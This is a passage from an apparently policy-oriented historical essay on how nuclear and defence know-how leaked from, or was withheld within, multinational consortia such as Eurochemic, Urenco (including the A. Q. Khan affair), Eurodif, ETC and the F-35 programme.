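There is little sign that WAK's design was copied from Eurochemic. Purex was an American process, which the plants at Savannah River and Hanford had used since 1954 and 1956, so its use at Karlsruhe is not evidence of copying from Mol. The main dispute over WAK's design was also with an American company, General Electric, which had once run Hanford. It pressed the ministry and German industry to adopt its newer Aqua-Fluor process, which relied on fluorine chemistry, but the German firms insisted on Purex. Baumgärtner, who wrote the part of the article on WAK, thought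 that events had proved them right, because General Electric's own plant now began with a Purex stage and the next large American plants would use Purex alone. He compared WAK with those American plants and mentioned Eurochemic only in a table.

He also credited research in Germany with the plant's new features. The Karlsruhe centre had spent four years developing fast extractors, which limit damage to the solvent by shortening its contact with the radioactive solution. The centre had also worked with industry to prepare a stage for recovering neptunium. Scientists and technicians from WAK later took part in many of the centre's experiments, which helped carry its methods into the plant. One would look for this kind of personal transfer between Mol and Karlsruhe, but here it took place within Germany.

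The dates allow for some influence from Mol, but not much. Hoechst made its proposal in the year construction began at Mol, and the ministry made its decision well over a year before the joint plant opened. Neither could have relied on experience of running the plant, although they might have drawn on its design work. WAK took about three years to build and Mol took six. Experience from Mol could explain the difference, but so could WAK's smaller size and the fact that it answered to only one government. The difference also disappears when counting from the political commitment, since Mol opened seven years after the Eurochemic treaty came into force and WAK began active operation almost seven years after the ministry's decision.

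WAK was built because the ministry wanted interested German companies to learn how to operate a reprocessing plant. *Operating experience with WAK* describes the results as groundwork for a large plant. The companies could have sent people to Eurochemic's plant at Mol to learn this, but presumably they wanted a complete team under their own control, which a few secondees to an international plant would not have given them.

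### EUREX at Saluggia

Italy's plant, EUREX at Saluggia in Piedmont, had a narrower task. Baumgärtner and Merz list its capacity as three to six fuel elements a day from materials testing reactors, which use highly enriched uranium. CNEN, the Italian nuclear energy committee, owned the plant.

The treaty lists CNEN's predecessor, a national research committee in Rome, among the founders of Eurochemic. In effect, the same Italian body helped pay for the joint plant and owned the national one, and it could have moved its people from Mol to Saluggia without asking permission. The two plants also did similar work, since Eurochemic recovered 1,363 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from research fuel.

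This shows an opportunity for member leakage but does not show that any took place. Neither Belgoprocess nor Baumgärtner and Merz mention an engineer or contractor who worked on both plants, and plants of different designs can treat the same type of fuel. The evidence for EUREX is only a common owner and overlapping dates, which is weaker than the evidence for WAK. Staff lists from Mol and Saluggia with names in common would strengthen it.

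### Why the joint plant closed

Belgoprocess holds the members responsible, saying that France and Germany quit the partnership soon after the plant opened because they wanted to control industrial reprocessing themselves, and that Mol could not compete with their large national projects. "Quit" may be too strong. Eurochemic's *Activity Report 1980* (1981) lists governments, public bodies or firms from eleven countries as shareholders at the end of 1980, and Belgoprocess also says that all thirteen countries helped fund the plant's dismantling. France and Germany may have kept up some of their obligations while planning to reprocess their fuel elsewhere.

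The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gave much the same explanation as Belgoprocess, blaming the plant's small size and competition from national projects, but without singling out any country. Its shorter notice of Wolff's history, *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90*, added that the company had been "unable to promote a joint industrial policy". Figures from Baumgärtner and Merz show how unequal the competition was.

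| Plant | Owner | Capacity per day | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoule, France | CEA | 1–2 tonnes | 1958 |
| Windscale, Britain (new plant) | UK Atomic Energy Authority | 5 tonnes | 1964 |
| La Hague, France | CEA | 3–4 tonnes | 1966 |
| Mol, Belgium | Eurochemic | 0.4 tonnes | 1966 |
| Karlsruhe, West Germany | Federal government | 0.175 tonnes | 1970 (expected) |

La Hague opened in the same year as Mol and could treat eight to ten times as much fuel. Size matters in reprocessing because even a small plant needs heavy shielding and remote handling. The Mol plant could treat at most 60 tonnes a year, yet it had forty separate cells with concrete walls up to a metre and a half thick.

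The Mol plant never had enough fuel to use even that capacity. The company delayed the start until enough fuel had arrived, and the plant averaged about 30 tonnes a year from 1968, when regular operation began. Only 95.5 tonnes in all came from commercial reactors. On paper, Windscale could have treated that amount in less than three weeks, although it was built for one kind of fuel and could not simply have taken Mol's mixture. Demand was low partly because of the competition, since fuel that the French or Germans kept at home did not go to Mol.

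The largest rival plants cannot have depended on people trained at Mol, so leakage through those people does not explain the part these plants played in Eurochemic's closure. Britain was not a member, and the plant at Marcoule was running before construction began at Mol. La Hague started up too early to have employed anyone with experience of operating the joint plant, though French contractors may have learned something from building the joint plant. France's skill in extracting plutonium went back to Bertrand Goldschmidt and the wartime project, so La Hague drew more on that earlier transfer than on Eurochemic.

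The German plant is harder to dismiss. WAK was less than half the size of Mol, and it treated only about 200 tonnes of fuel between 1971 and 1990, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Reprocessing Plant Karlsruhe*. That is about ten tonnes a year, which would have been trivial for La Hague but was not far below what Mol received annually from all commercial reactors. Losing German fuel could therefore have hurt Mol, which was already half empty. Even then, leakage would be to blame only if Germany had needed Mol to build WAK. It probably did not, because it had Hoechst's study, an established American process and the research centre at Karlsruhe.

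Competition and low demand are therefore enough to explain why Eurochemic stopped reprocessing at the end of 1974, and the company gave economic reasons for the decision. Even if none of its staff had returned to their home countries, the plant at Mol would still have been small and competing with La Hague and Windscale. To survive, Eurochemic would have needed its members to pay for a much larger joint plant and send their fuel there. The members had been willing to share reprocessing skills, but those with the most fuel and money preferred to build up the industry in their own countries.

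Belgium, the host, ended up with the plant. More than 190 employees maintained it for about ten years in case it reopened. In 1978 the Belgian government agreed to take over the site, intending to reprocess only Belgian fuel there, which would have turned the pooled project into a national one. The government dropped this plan in the mid-1980s, and Belgoprocess began to dismantle the plant in 1989, developing machines for cleaning contaminated concrete and metal that attracted interest abroad. The founders had set out to train people in reprocessing, but the expertise easiest to trace from Mol today is in dismantling a reprocessing plant.

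## How centrifuge know-how left Urenco

Eurochemic's largest members preferred to reprocess their fuel at home, but Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany have worked together since 1970 on uranium enrichment, an earlier stage of the fuel cycle. Their company, Urenco, is nevertheless Europe's best-known source of leaked nuclear know-how. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors for three and a half years, then went home and ran Pakistan's enrichment programme. Pakistan never belonged to Urenco, so the know-how leaked to an outsider rather than a partner, although people often cite the case as a warning about sharing technology with partners.

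### Enrichment and the centrifuge

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with a few percent of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and bomb designers want around 90 percent. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight. In a gas centrifuge, a gas containing uranium spins very fast inside a slim cylinder. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas so little that a plant passes it through a long series of them, called a cascade.

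A centrifuge cascade that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Jack Boureston, a proliferation analyst, pointed out in a 2004 article for Nuclear Engineering International that a cascade needs far less electricity than some older enrichment methods and is easier to hide. The hard part is building centrifuges that stay balanced at high speed.

People had already carried centrifuge designs between countries before Urenco existed. In 1946 Gernot Zippe went from a Soviet detention camp to a laboratory at Sukhumi on the Black Sea, where he developed centrifuges with other German scientists. After leaving the Soviet Union he improved his designs at the German firm Degussa, and from 1958 to 1960 he worked with American specialists at the University of Virginia. West Germany's centrifuge programme therefore drew partly on skills Zippe had learned in Soviet captivity.

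### The Treaty of Almelo

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, agreeing to develop centrifuges together and use them commercially. According to Bannink's *Urenco 1970‒2020*, enrichment had until then been mainly an American and Soviet monopoly. Boureston suggests that European governments feared the United States could leave their power reactors without fuel. The treaty merged centrifuge work already under way in all three countries.

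In 1971 the national partners, British Nuclear Fuels, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN) and the German firm Uranit, founded Urenco to market their enrichment services. British Nuclear Fuels also helped pay for the plant at Almelo in the eastern Netherlands, and the Dutch and Germans helped pay for the British plant at Capenhurst, as a minister told the British parliament (Hansard, 1979).

The three governments agreed on security rules, but each applied them on its own territory. All three had to consent before a national of any other country could see centrifuge secrets, according to *The Khan Affair (1972-1979)*, a summary of one British government file on the case. In practice, each government relied on the other two to vet their own staff and contractors and to ask for consent when it was required.

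One of those contractors was the Physical Dynamic Research Laboratory in Amsterdam, known by its Dutch initials, FDO. It did research for UCN and developed ways to manufacture centrifuge parts.

### Khan at FDO

Khan came to Europe in 1961 and earned an engineering degree at Delft and a doctorate in metallurgy at Leuven. He started at FDO in May 1972. Within a week he visited the Almelo plant to see how the centrifuges worked, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). He had no clearance for the site but went back many times with his employers' consent.

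Accounts differ on what he was allowed to read. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) reported that he could read nothing above confidential. The British file contains two versions. In one, he was cleared only for the lowest grade, "restricted", and received secret papers through a misunderstanding. In the other, the Dutch had cleared him for secret work but nobody had told the three governments' joint committee, and a security officer had to retire over the omission.

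In May 1974 India exploded its first nuclear device. That September, Laufer reports, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Later that year UCN asked him to translate documents on two German centrifuges, the G-1 and the G-2, into Dutch, and he had them to himself for 16 days. A veteran of the programme explained to Boureston that UCN was "in a hurry" to set up the German machine in the Netherlands. The partners were sharing designs as the treaty intended, which gave a Dutch contractor's employee access to German secrets.

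Khan also spent several days in a part of the Almelo site nicknamed the "brain box", and people saw him in the production area with a writing pad. When FDO needed some of its manufacturing reports in English, he offered his wife as translator and took the reports home.

Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, told officials in 1976 that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), the Dutch interior ministry's review of how the authorities had treated Veerman, accepts that he twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975 to report a foreign colleague. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name.

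That October FDO moved Khan off enrichment work. Dutch officials had become worried about him, and he had reportedly asked suspicious questions at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with his family, supposedly on holiday, and later resigned by post. The delayed resignation may be why some Dutch accounts date the end of his employment to March 1976.

### What he took with him

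Khan took home some combination of designs, practical familiarity with centrifuges and the names of suppliers. Sources disagree most about the designs. Laufer lists copied blueprints for centrifuges and components, and intelligence and law enforcement officials gave the Los Angeles Times a similar account. But according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, a Urenco spokesman said after Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests that, as far as the company knew, Khan had never obtained any information.

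In January 2006 the Dutch economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told the lower house of parliament that Khan had probably taken no blueprints but had taken contacts with Urenco's suppliers and knowledge about them. Brinkhorst, who had asked questions about the affair as a member of parliament in 1979, said that no sign of stolen blueprints had appeared since then. Farah Karimi, an opposition member, objected that inspectors had since found drawings in Iran that supposedly matched the ones Khan took.

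The machines Pakistan built are evidence against Brinkhorst's account. Pakistan's first working centrifuge, the P-1, was adapted from the German G-1, one of the two designs Khan had translated. According to Boureston, the Dutch investigation also concluded that Pakistan had obtained the design of a UCN centrifuge and reproduced it. Copying such precise machines probably required more than memory, although detailed notes might have served as well as blueprints. Khan still lacked some information in 1977, when he wrote to Veerman from Pakistan asking for photographs of items that the Dutch classified as state secrets.

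Khan had read about more of the centrifuge technology than he had worked on. As a metallurgist, he worked on strengthening the metal parts of centrifuges, and he had seen the production area and the plant. He had not designed a complete centrifuge or run a cascade, so Pakistan's engineers still had much to learn by trial and error.

The supplier contacts are easier to trace. Khan left with details of nearly 100 companies that sold centrifuge parts and materials. Pakistan had begun buying from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975, while he was still at FDO. That month, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for equipment to control centrifuge motors. In 1976 another Dutch firm, Van Doorne's Transmissie, supplied 6,200 steel tubes. The official Dutch report left out the firm's name, but a law student in Tilburg worked it out and published it in the university newspaper,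 according to a cable in the National Security Archive.

One of Khan's personal contacts, a Dutch businessman named Slebos, visited him in connection with his research at FDO and later became one of his main suppliers. FDO's former lawyer told the interior ministry that the company was under investigation for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request after he had left. Dutch courts acquitted FDO and Van Doorne's Transmissie in 1984 but sentenced Slebos to twelve months in prison the next year for illegal exports, according to Kernenergie in Nederland.

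Officials still thought such company names worth protecting thirty years later, and blacked them out when the government released the annexes to its 1979 inquiry. Brinkhorst (2005) explained in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* that this was partly because knowing which firms made certain parts could help someone else build a centrifuge. He later described the information in the report as a kind of shopping list.

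### Pakistan's first enriched uranium

Pakistan decided to seek nuclear weapons in about 1972, when Khan had barely started at FDO. It worked on both routes to a bomb, extracting plutonium and enriching uranium. Boureston thinks Pakistan may have turned more towards enrichment after the United States pressed other countries not to help it extract plutonium.

Khan joined the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission in 1976 but soon fell out with it. In July Bhutto gave him independent control of enrichment, and he founded his own laboratory. It had working prototypes in 1978 and first enriched uranium at Kahuta on 4 April that year, less than 28 months after Khan left Amsterdam.

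Pakistan enriched only a little uranium at first, and it did not have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon until the mid-1980s, about a decade after Khan's return. The country's atomic energy commission, not Khan's laboratory, built its first generation of weapons. Many experts told the Los Angeles Times that Khan's reputation as the father of the Pakistani bomb was exaggerated.

Without Khan, Pakistan would still have had India as a rival and two routes to a bomb. It might eventually have developed a centrifuge by itself, since R. Scott Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes found that several states had built simple machines without much foreign help. Khan gave Pakistan a working design and a list of firms that knew how to make the parts. Both must have saved time, perhaps several years, but nobody can measure how much. He also ran the enrichment programme for about 25 years, far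 longer than most people who bring know-how to a programme remain useful, and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya.

### The Dutch inquiry and the 4-M

The Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), an official inquiry by several Dutch ministries, concluded that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges. This included work on the 4-M, then the most modern Dutch design, whose drawings he "may" have seen. The report remained secret for 26 years, although parliament discussed an adapted version in 1980.

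The Dutch broadcaster VPRO obtained the report before its release and treated as certain what the report said only "may" have happened. According to VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), a handwritten annex lists the work FDO had given Khan for each type of centrifuge. For the 4-M, this included research on metals and welding and, from 1975, translating manufacturing reports. VPRO accused the government of hiding the truth from parliament, because it had always said that Khan had access only to outdated machines.

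The annex shows that Khan worked on the 4-M, which is more than the government had admitted, but not that he saw a full set of drawings. Someone can study a weld or translate a report on one component without learning how to build the whole machine.

Inspections in Iran and Libya raised the question again, since both had received their technology through Pakistan. Mark Hibbs, a journalist at the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel*, concluded in January 2005 that this technology included the 4-M. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had identified the P-1 as a G-1, and experts close to Urenco also called them basically identical. Boureston, whose article Hibbs had helped with, thought the public descriptions of Iran's machines were still too inconsistent to settle the question. It is therefore fairly certain that Khan passed on the German designs, but less certain that he passed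 on the 4-M.

### Was it theft?

*The Khan Affair (1972-1979)* challenges the usual story that Khan stole the technology. Its author, who had earlier described the case as theft, found nothing in the British file to suggest that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974. Khan's employers gave him secret papers he should not have seen and let him take documents home. On this reading, the Dutch were largely to blame, and Khan decided what to do with the knowledge only after India's nuclear test.

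The author warns against relying on a single file, and this one is clearly slanted because British officials had good reason to stress Dutch failings. There is also evidence that Khan did not start out innocently. Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he joined FDO because he was asking about technical matters unrelated to his work.

Khan had already offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Bhutto, in September 1974 when UCN gave him his most valuable access, to the German documents, late that year. Carelessness explains how he got the papers, but it does not make his later use of them innocent. His requests for photographs in 1975 and 1977 were certainly deliberate.

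The rules had a weakness that better enforcement would not have fixed. According to the British file, officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see information useful for making weapons, but vetting had a different purpose from non-proliferation controls. It also says that people may not have regarded Pakistan as a risk in the mid-1970s. If so, the joint committee might have approved Khan even if the Dutch had asked for its approval. Brinkhorst told parliament that centrifuge technology was not secret until the early 1970s, but *The Khan Affair* says that the United States had insisted on classifying it in the 1960s.

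No court ever ruled on whether Khan stole designs. Dutch prosecutors could not prove that he had, so they charged him over two letters in which he asked for classified information. An Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence on 14 November 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons, and in 1986 prosecutors decided not to retry him because the events were too long ago. Most of the case file has disappeared. The Dutch archives inspectorate thought that officials had probably destroyed it under the normal rules, but could not rule out that somebody had borrowed it and never returned it.

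### How long the partners waited to hear

In September 1976 Veerman repeated his suspicions, this time in detail, at a meeting with managers of FDO's parent company and an officer of the Dutch security service. The following summer he showed FDO's management the letter in which Khan asked for photographs. According to a security service report that the interior ministry quotes, a director told him that the letter would be dangerous for FDO if it reached the police, and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused to hand it over. FDO dismissed him in 1978, citing a lack of work, but the Dutch whistleblowers authority later found it plausible that his reports were connected with the dismissal.

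Britain may have had hints by 1978, when a British company's sale of electronic equipment to Pakistan prompted investigations that led to Khan. The joint committee discussed him in June 1979, more than three and a half years after FDO had moved him to other work. The Labour politician Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, why the Dutch had taken four years to inform Britain. Thatcher neither accepted nor corrected the figure in her reply, recorded in Hansard (1980). She said the Dutch inquiry had examined how far officials in The Hague had understood the significance of Khan's activities, but that she could not discuss its findings. The delay may therefore have come from ignorance as much as concealment, although a contractor's wish to have evidence burned probably added to it.

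The United States may have helped Khan avoid arrest. Laufer reports that American intelligence twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that it could keep watching him. Former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers also spoke of American interference, but the justice minister in 2006 found no trace of it in the records.

The partnership continued after the leak. Thatcher raised the matter with her Dutch counterpart, Dries van Agt, in December 1979, but she declined Dalyell's suggestion of a joint inquiry with Germany (Hansard 1979). The three governments agreed to prevent another leak. A spy scandal had helped to end Anglo-American sharing in 1946, but Urenco's members had much more to lose from a break, since they had paid for each other's plants and built a business together.

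### The German specialists in Iraq

The Dutch tightened security in their own part of the project, but Boureston says the other members did not learn the same lesson. About ten years later, Iraq obtained Urenco technology through German companies.

*Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001), which draws on what Iraq disclosed after the 1991 Gulf War, reports that Iraqi engineers realised early on that they could not make the parts of a modern centrifuge accurately enough, so they sought help from people who could. At least two experts from MAN Technologie, a German firm that worked in partnership with Urenco, gave them blueprints and advice for the G-1. Iraq also acquired an almost complete set of drawings for a much more advanced Urenco machine. Inspectors later found drawings in Iraq that still carried Uranit's proprietary markings.

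Even with drawings, Iraq needed someone to show its engineers what to do. Karl Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge expert, showed an Iraqi delegation a highly sensitive part at his company in Bavaria. He also agreed to program a machine for making such parts, which Iraq had ordered from a Swiss firm, and expected to spend several weeks in Iraq doing so. The machine never arrived, because Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and international sanctions followed.

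Twenty-two members of Iraq's centrifuge programme also went to Germany in 1989 to take a course at Interatom, a company that built cascades for Urenco. They concealed their purpose, and one of them got into a hall where he could copy the layout of a cascade. When an Interatom official told one of the Iraqi leaders that his colleagues were asking sensitive questions, the leader warned them to be more careful.

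Iraq started work on centrifuges in the early 1980s but did not plan to have a cascade of 500 machines running until 1996, and the war ended the programme long before then. Pakistan looks fast by comparison, though Iraq received its best help late in the 1980s and had little time to use it. The difference still fits Carrigan's finding that returning nationals were the main carriers of nuclear know-how. Khan could spend years solving problems in his own laboratory, whereas Schaab had planned to visit Iraq for only a few weeks.

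Brinkhorst told parliament in 2006 that governments can license exports of equipment, but that knowledge in people's heads is much harder to control.

### The members' own record

After the Iraqi discoveries, investigators examined security throughout Urenco and found no evidence that any of its own staff had passed technology to outsiders. Boureston heard this from IAEA officials and from company experts, who had an interest in saying so. But it fits the known cases, since FDO, MAN and Interatom were contractors or industrial partners that worked with Urenco's secrets without being under its direct control. In 1987 it also emerged that two Czech trainees might have had access to FDO's centrifuge research from 1968, before Urenco existed. Urenco responded to the findings about Iraq by severely limiting what consultants and contractors could see, and it later supplied centrifuges abroad as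 black boxes.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany did not use what they had learned from one another to set up rival national enrichment industries, although all three had the people to do so. The Dutch had studied German machines closely enough to build them at Almelo, and by 2004 the partners had worked together on several generations of centrifuge. That none of them left suggests that access to a partner's know-how is not enough to make a member leave.

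Urenco's members probably stayed because leaving offered them little. Britain and the Netherlands had plants on their own soil that the other members helped pay for, so their engineers could work at home without leaving the project. France and Germany could not get this from Eurochemic, whose only plant was in Belgium. Urenco's members also gained a larger business than any of them could easily have built alone, and an alternative to depending on the United States for fuel.

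None of Urenco's three member governments needed it for a weapon. Britain already had the bomb, and the Dutch and West German governments were not trying to build one. Their loyalty to the project therefore does not show what a member would have done if it had wanted a bomb as much as Pakistan did after India's test.

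## Consortia that withheld the core technology

Urenco's members shared their centrifuge designs with one another, but other consortia have taken partners' money while limiting the central know-how to a few participants. France did this with Eurodif, an enrichment company whose foreign partners bought a right to fuel. After Khan's leak, Urenco's own governments began supplying centrifuges that buyers may not open. In the F-35 fighter programme, allies make parts, but the United States keeps the software source code to itself. There is little sign that any partner learned the withheld technology through these arrangements, though two partners, Iran and Turkey, ran national programmes anyway.

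### Eurodif

France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden formed Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium for power stations at a single plant in France. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that the partners helped pay for the plant and bought their enrichment from it, but took no part in running it. French law alone governed the company, and only France had access to the technology. This protected the know-how but left the partners poorly placed to judge decisions about their own money, such as whether to invest in a new process.

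The plant opened in 1979 at Tricastin in the Rhône valley. It used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a series of membranes until it contains enough uranium-235. In a French Senate report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, Pintat (2005) noted that the process needed so much electricity that three of the four reactors at the neighbouring power station supplied only Eurodif.

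Sweden withdrew from Eurodif in 1974, and Iran took over its 10 percent share. According to Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant*, the Franco-Iranian agreement of that June also covered the training of Iranian scientists and "Iran's access to the uranium enrichment industry". The phrase could mean teaching Iran how to enrich uranium or only giving it a share in an enrichment company, and Iran seems to have received only the share. It held this through a Franco-Iranian company called Sofidif. According to a 1977 American report quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Sofidif owned 25 percent of Eurodif, and Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif. France owned 28 percent of Eurodif directly, or 43 percent including its part of Sofidif. Italy owned 25 percent, and Belgium and Spain 11 percent each.

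In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion to build the Eurodif plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the plant's output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. After the revolution of 1979 the new government, which at first had no interest in nuclear power, cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. It wanted the loan back with interest, while France wanted compensation for the cancelled orders. They settled at the end of 1991, when Iran received $1.6 billion and French firms recovered part of their losses from an export insurer. By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and was asking for enriched uranium under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990, and Iran never received any fuel from Eurodif.

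Stimson Center's *Broken past, broken promises make no uranium enrichment a deal-breaker for Iran* says that the Europeans reneged on the deal, but Iran had cancelled its own orders first. Still, France kept a billion dollars of Iranian money for more than a decade, and Iran remained a shareholder with no right to the product.

Sources disagree about whether Iran learned anything through its shares. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that the 1991 settlement gave Iran no access to technology. Sofidif merely took part in Eurodif's supervisory board and passed on dividends, and France was by then blocking Iran's dividends under United Nations sanctions. The Sunday Herald's *Iran has shares in French nuclear facility* claimed that Iran had been learning about the latest enrichment technology through its involvement, and reported that Iran had representatives on Sofidif's board.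 The ministry had an obvious interest in denying this. But Eurodif used diffusion, whereas Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges based on those that Khan had sold, so Iran would have learned little about balancing a centrifuge rotor even from the full set of board papers.

Iran began enriching uranium to 3.5 percent in 2006, according to GPS Daily's *Uranium enrichment*, and later reached 60 percent. It might have done so even if Eurodif had supplied it with enriched uranium. The Stimson Center reports that the Shah had already wanted to make reactor fuel in Iran, until the United States persuaded him to import it.

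The European partners appear to have been content to buy enriched uranium. In 2007 the French ministry still counted European companies among Eurodif's shareholders. Pintat's report includes a table of the world's enrichment producers, supplied by Areva, the French nuclear group that ran Eurodif. It lists none in Belgium, Italy, Spain or Sweden. Sweden had left Eurodif before the plant opened, so a country could stay out of enrichment without belonging to the consortium. The other three may simply not have wanted an enrichment industry of their own.

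### Centrifuges in a black box

France was later on the other side of such an arrangement. By the early 2000s the Tricastin plant was nearing the end of its life. French researchers had spent years on laser enrichment, but independent experts concluded in 2000 that it would not be competitive in time. Centrifuges needed about a fiftieth of the electricity used by diffusion. According to Pintat, France had never possessed centrifuge technology, so Areva went to Urenco, its main European competitor.

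Urenco's governments had already worked out how to supply centrifuges to the United States without giving away the design. Under an agreement published by the UK Government (1990), Urenco could give an American joint venture only the classified information the venture needed to obtain licences and prepare to build and run a plant. The Treaty of Washington, published in Tractatenblad as *Overeenkomst betreffende de vestiging, bouw en exploitatie van een installatie* (1992), followed two years later and allows only peaceful, non-explosive uses. The United States may share the technology only with the other parties, must restrict classified information to authorised individuals, and needs the three governments' written consent to use what it receives for any other purpose.

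An annex also restricts what data can flow from the plant back to Urenco. American law treats much data about enrichment as secret, even when a European machine produces it. Urenco therefore had to write a guide to the classified data it expected the plant to generate, based on its experience in Europe. American officials would then check periodically that the data going back to Urenco contained nothing new to it.

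For France, the governments went further and put the know-how in a separate company. Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which designs and manufactures the centrifuges, belonged entirely to Urenco when Areva agreed in 2003 to buy half of it. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) explain in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* that ETC took over the know-how Urenco had built up over three decades, and that both owners now use it under licence while competing to sell enrichment.

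Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France set the rules for ETC in the Treaty of Cardiff, which they signed in 2005. According to the text in the UK Government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), owning shares in ETC does not give access to its classified information. The governments, Urenco and Areva must offer any commercial centrifuge research project to ETC first, and may pursue it elsewhere only if ETC declines. In exchange, Urenco and Areva are entitled to as many centrifuges as they certify they need. A committee of the four governments supervises ETC and decides unanimously, so each government can veto sending the technology elsewhere.

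Pintat stressed that Areva would get a licence and not a transfer of technology, though he also said that ETC would provide all the know-how needed to design, build and operate the French plant. In December 2005, Urenco officials told the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel*, in an article reposted by the campaign group Sortir du nucléaire, that Areva would see neither individual components nor design information for the centrifuge. The two accounts are compatible if Areva learned how to lay out and run a plant but not how to make the machines in it.

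Areva expected its new plant, Georges Besse II, to cost about €3 billion, with more than half of that going to centrifuge cascades. It also owed ETC a royalty based on the capacity of the machines delivered, and had made a first payment of €150 million in 2003 to acquire the technology.

ETC does not withhold everything. Hibbs and Rengifo describe "gray" areas in which it has shown limited classified information to regulators, who must check that a plant is safe, and to the people who build centrifuges for installation there. In the United States, a few people at the nuclear regulator and at Urenco's subsidiary have seen some design information. ETC divides up what it shows them, whereas Khan had received complete documents.

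So far the arrangement with France has lasted. The French nuclear regulator ASNR reports that Orano, Areva's successor, began extending Georges Besse II in 2024. France has the money and the scientists to try to develop its own centrifuge, but it would have to repeat decades of work to get a machine it can already order. The treaty also requires France to offer any commercial project to ETC first.

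Urenco's founding governments are less restricted than its customers. In June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had asked it to help re-establish a fuel cycle for military reactors. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). Britain stopped making it in 1962 and has since relied on the United States, which ended its own production of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

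The Treaty of Almelo forbids Urenco from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs, but not for submarine reactors. Most of the treaty's rules would not apply to a separate British plant that sold nothing commercially. The other governments could still use their influence in ETC to block the supply of centrifuges to the plant, though the panel expects them to allow it. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Britain had reserved the right, when Urenco was founded, to use the technology for national defence, and that Urenco "is obliged to cooperate".

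It is unclear whether anyone wrote this reservation down at the time. If the Dutch account is right, the plant would not count as leakage, because the founders had accepted this use of their common work. It would still be a national programme based on a pooled project, and a partner asked for it more than fifty years after that project began.

### The F-35 and its partners

The F-35, which the AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield has used as a model for a joint AI project, is an American stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin. Eight allies joined its development in three tiers, depending on how much they paid. Britain was alone in the top tier, Italy and the Netherlands were in the second, and Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey were in the third. Countries that paid more had more influence over the aircraft's requirements, and firms from all eight could compete for work on it.

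No tier included the source code, the program text that engineers need to change the aircraft's software. An air force without it can fly the jet but depends on the United States for changes such as adding its own weapons. Turkey has had the same problem with an older American fighter, the F-16. OSW's *Modernisation of Turkey's tactical air force faces challenges* (2026) reports that Turkey's talks on buying 40 new F-16s have dragged on partly because Turkey wants the source code so that it can fit Turkish missiles and radars.

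Turkish firms made parts for the F-35's airframe and engine. A manufacturer learns about materials, tolerances and inspection from such work, but is much less likely to learn why the designers chose a particular shape or how the software combines sensor data.

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying the Russian S-400 air-defence system. Six aircraft that Turkey had paid for stayed in storage in the United States, and in 2020 Washington imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency. On 1 December 2026 President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400s and would get F-35s, but the State Department said that Turkey's eligibility had not changed (Newdick, 2026, *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*). American law requires the government to certify that the Russian systems are gone and then wait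 90 days (Dnews, *Trump’s F-35 Pledge to Turkey Faces Congressional Test*).

### Where KAAN came from

Turkey decided to develop its own stealth fighter, KAAN, years before it was expelled from the F-35 programme. European Security & Defence's *Kaan progresses bolstered by international interest* (2025) dates the decision to the end of 2010. Turkish Aerospace Industries (TAI) received a $1.8 billion contract to design and develop the aircraft in 2016, while Turkey was still an F-35 partner. Turkey planned to fly both. RUSI's *TF-X*, a 2017 analysis from a British defence institute, describes KAAN as an air combat fighter that would complement the F-35, which is better suited to striking ground targets. Turkey therefore wanted a national fighter even as a member of the F-35 programme, and its expulsion made KAAN more urgent.

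KAAN first flew on 21 February 2024, for 13 minutes with its landing gear down. Its two F110 engines came from the American company General Electric.

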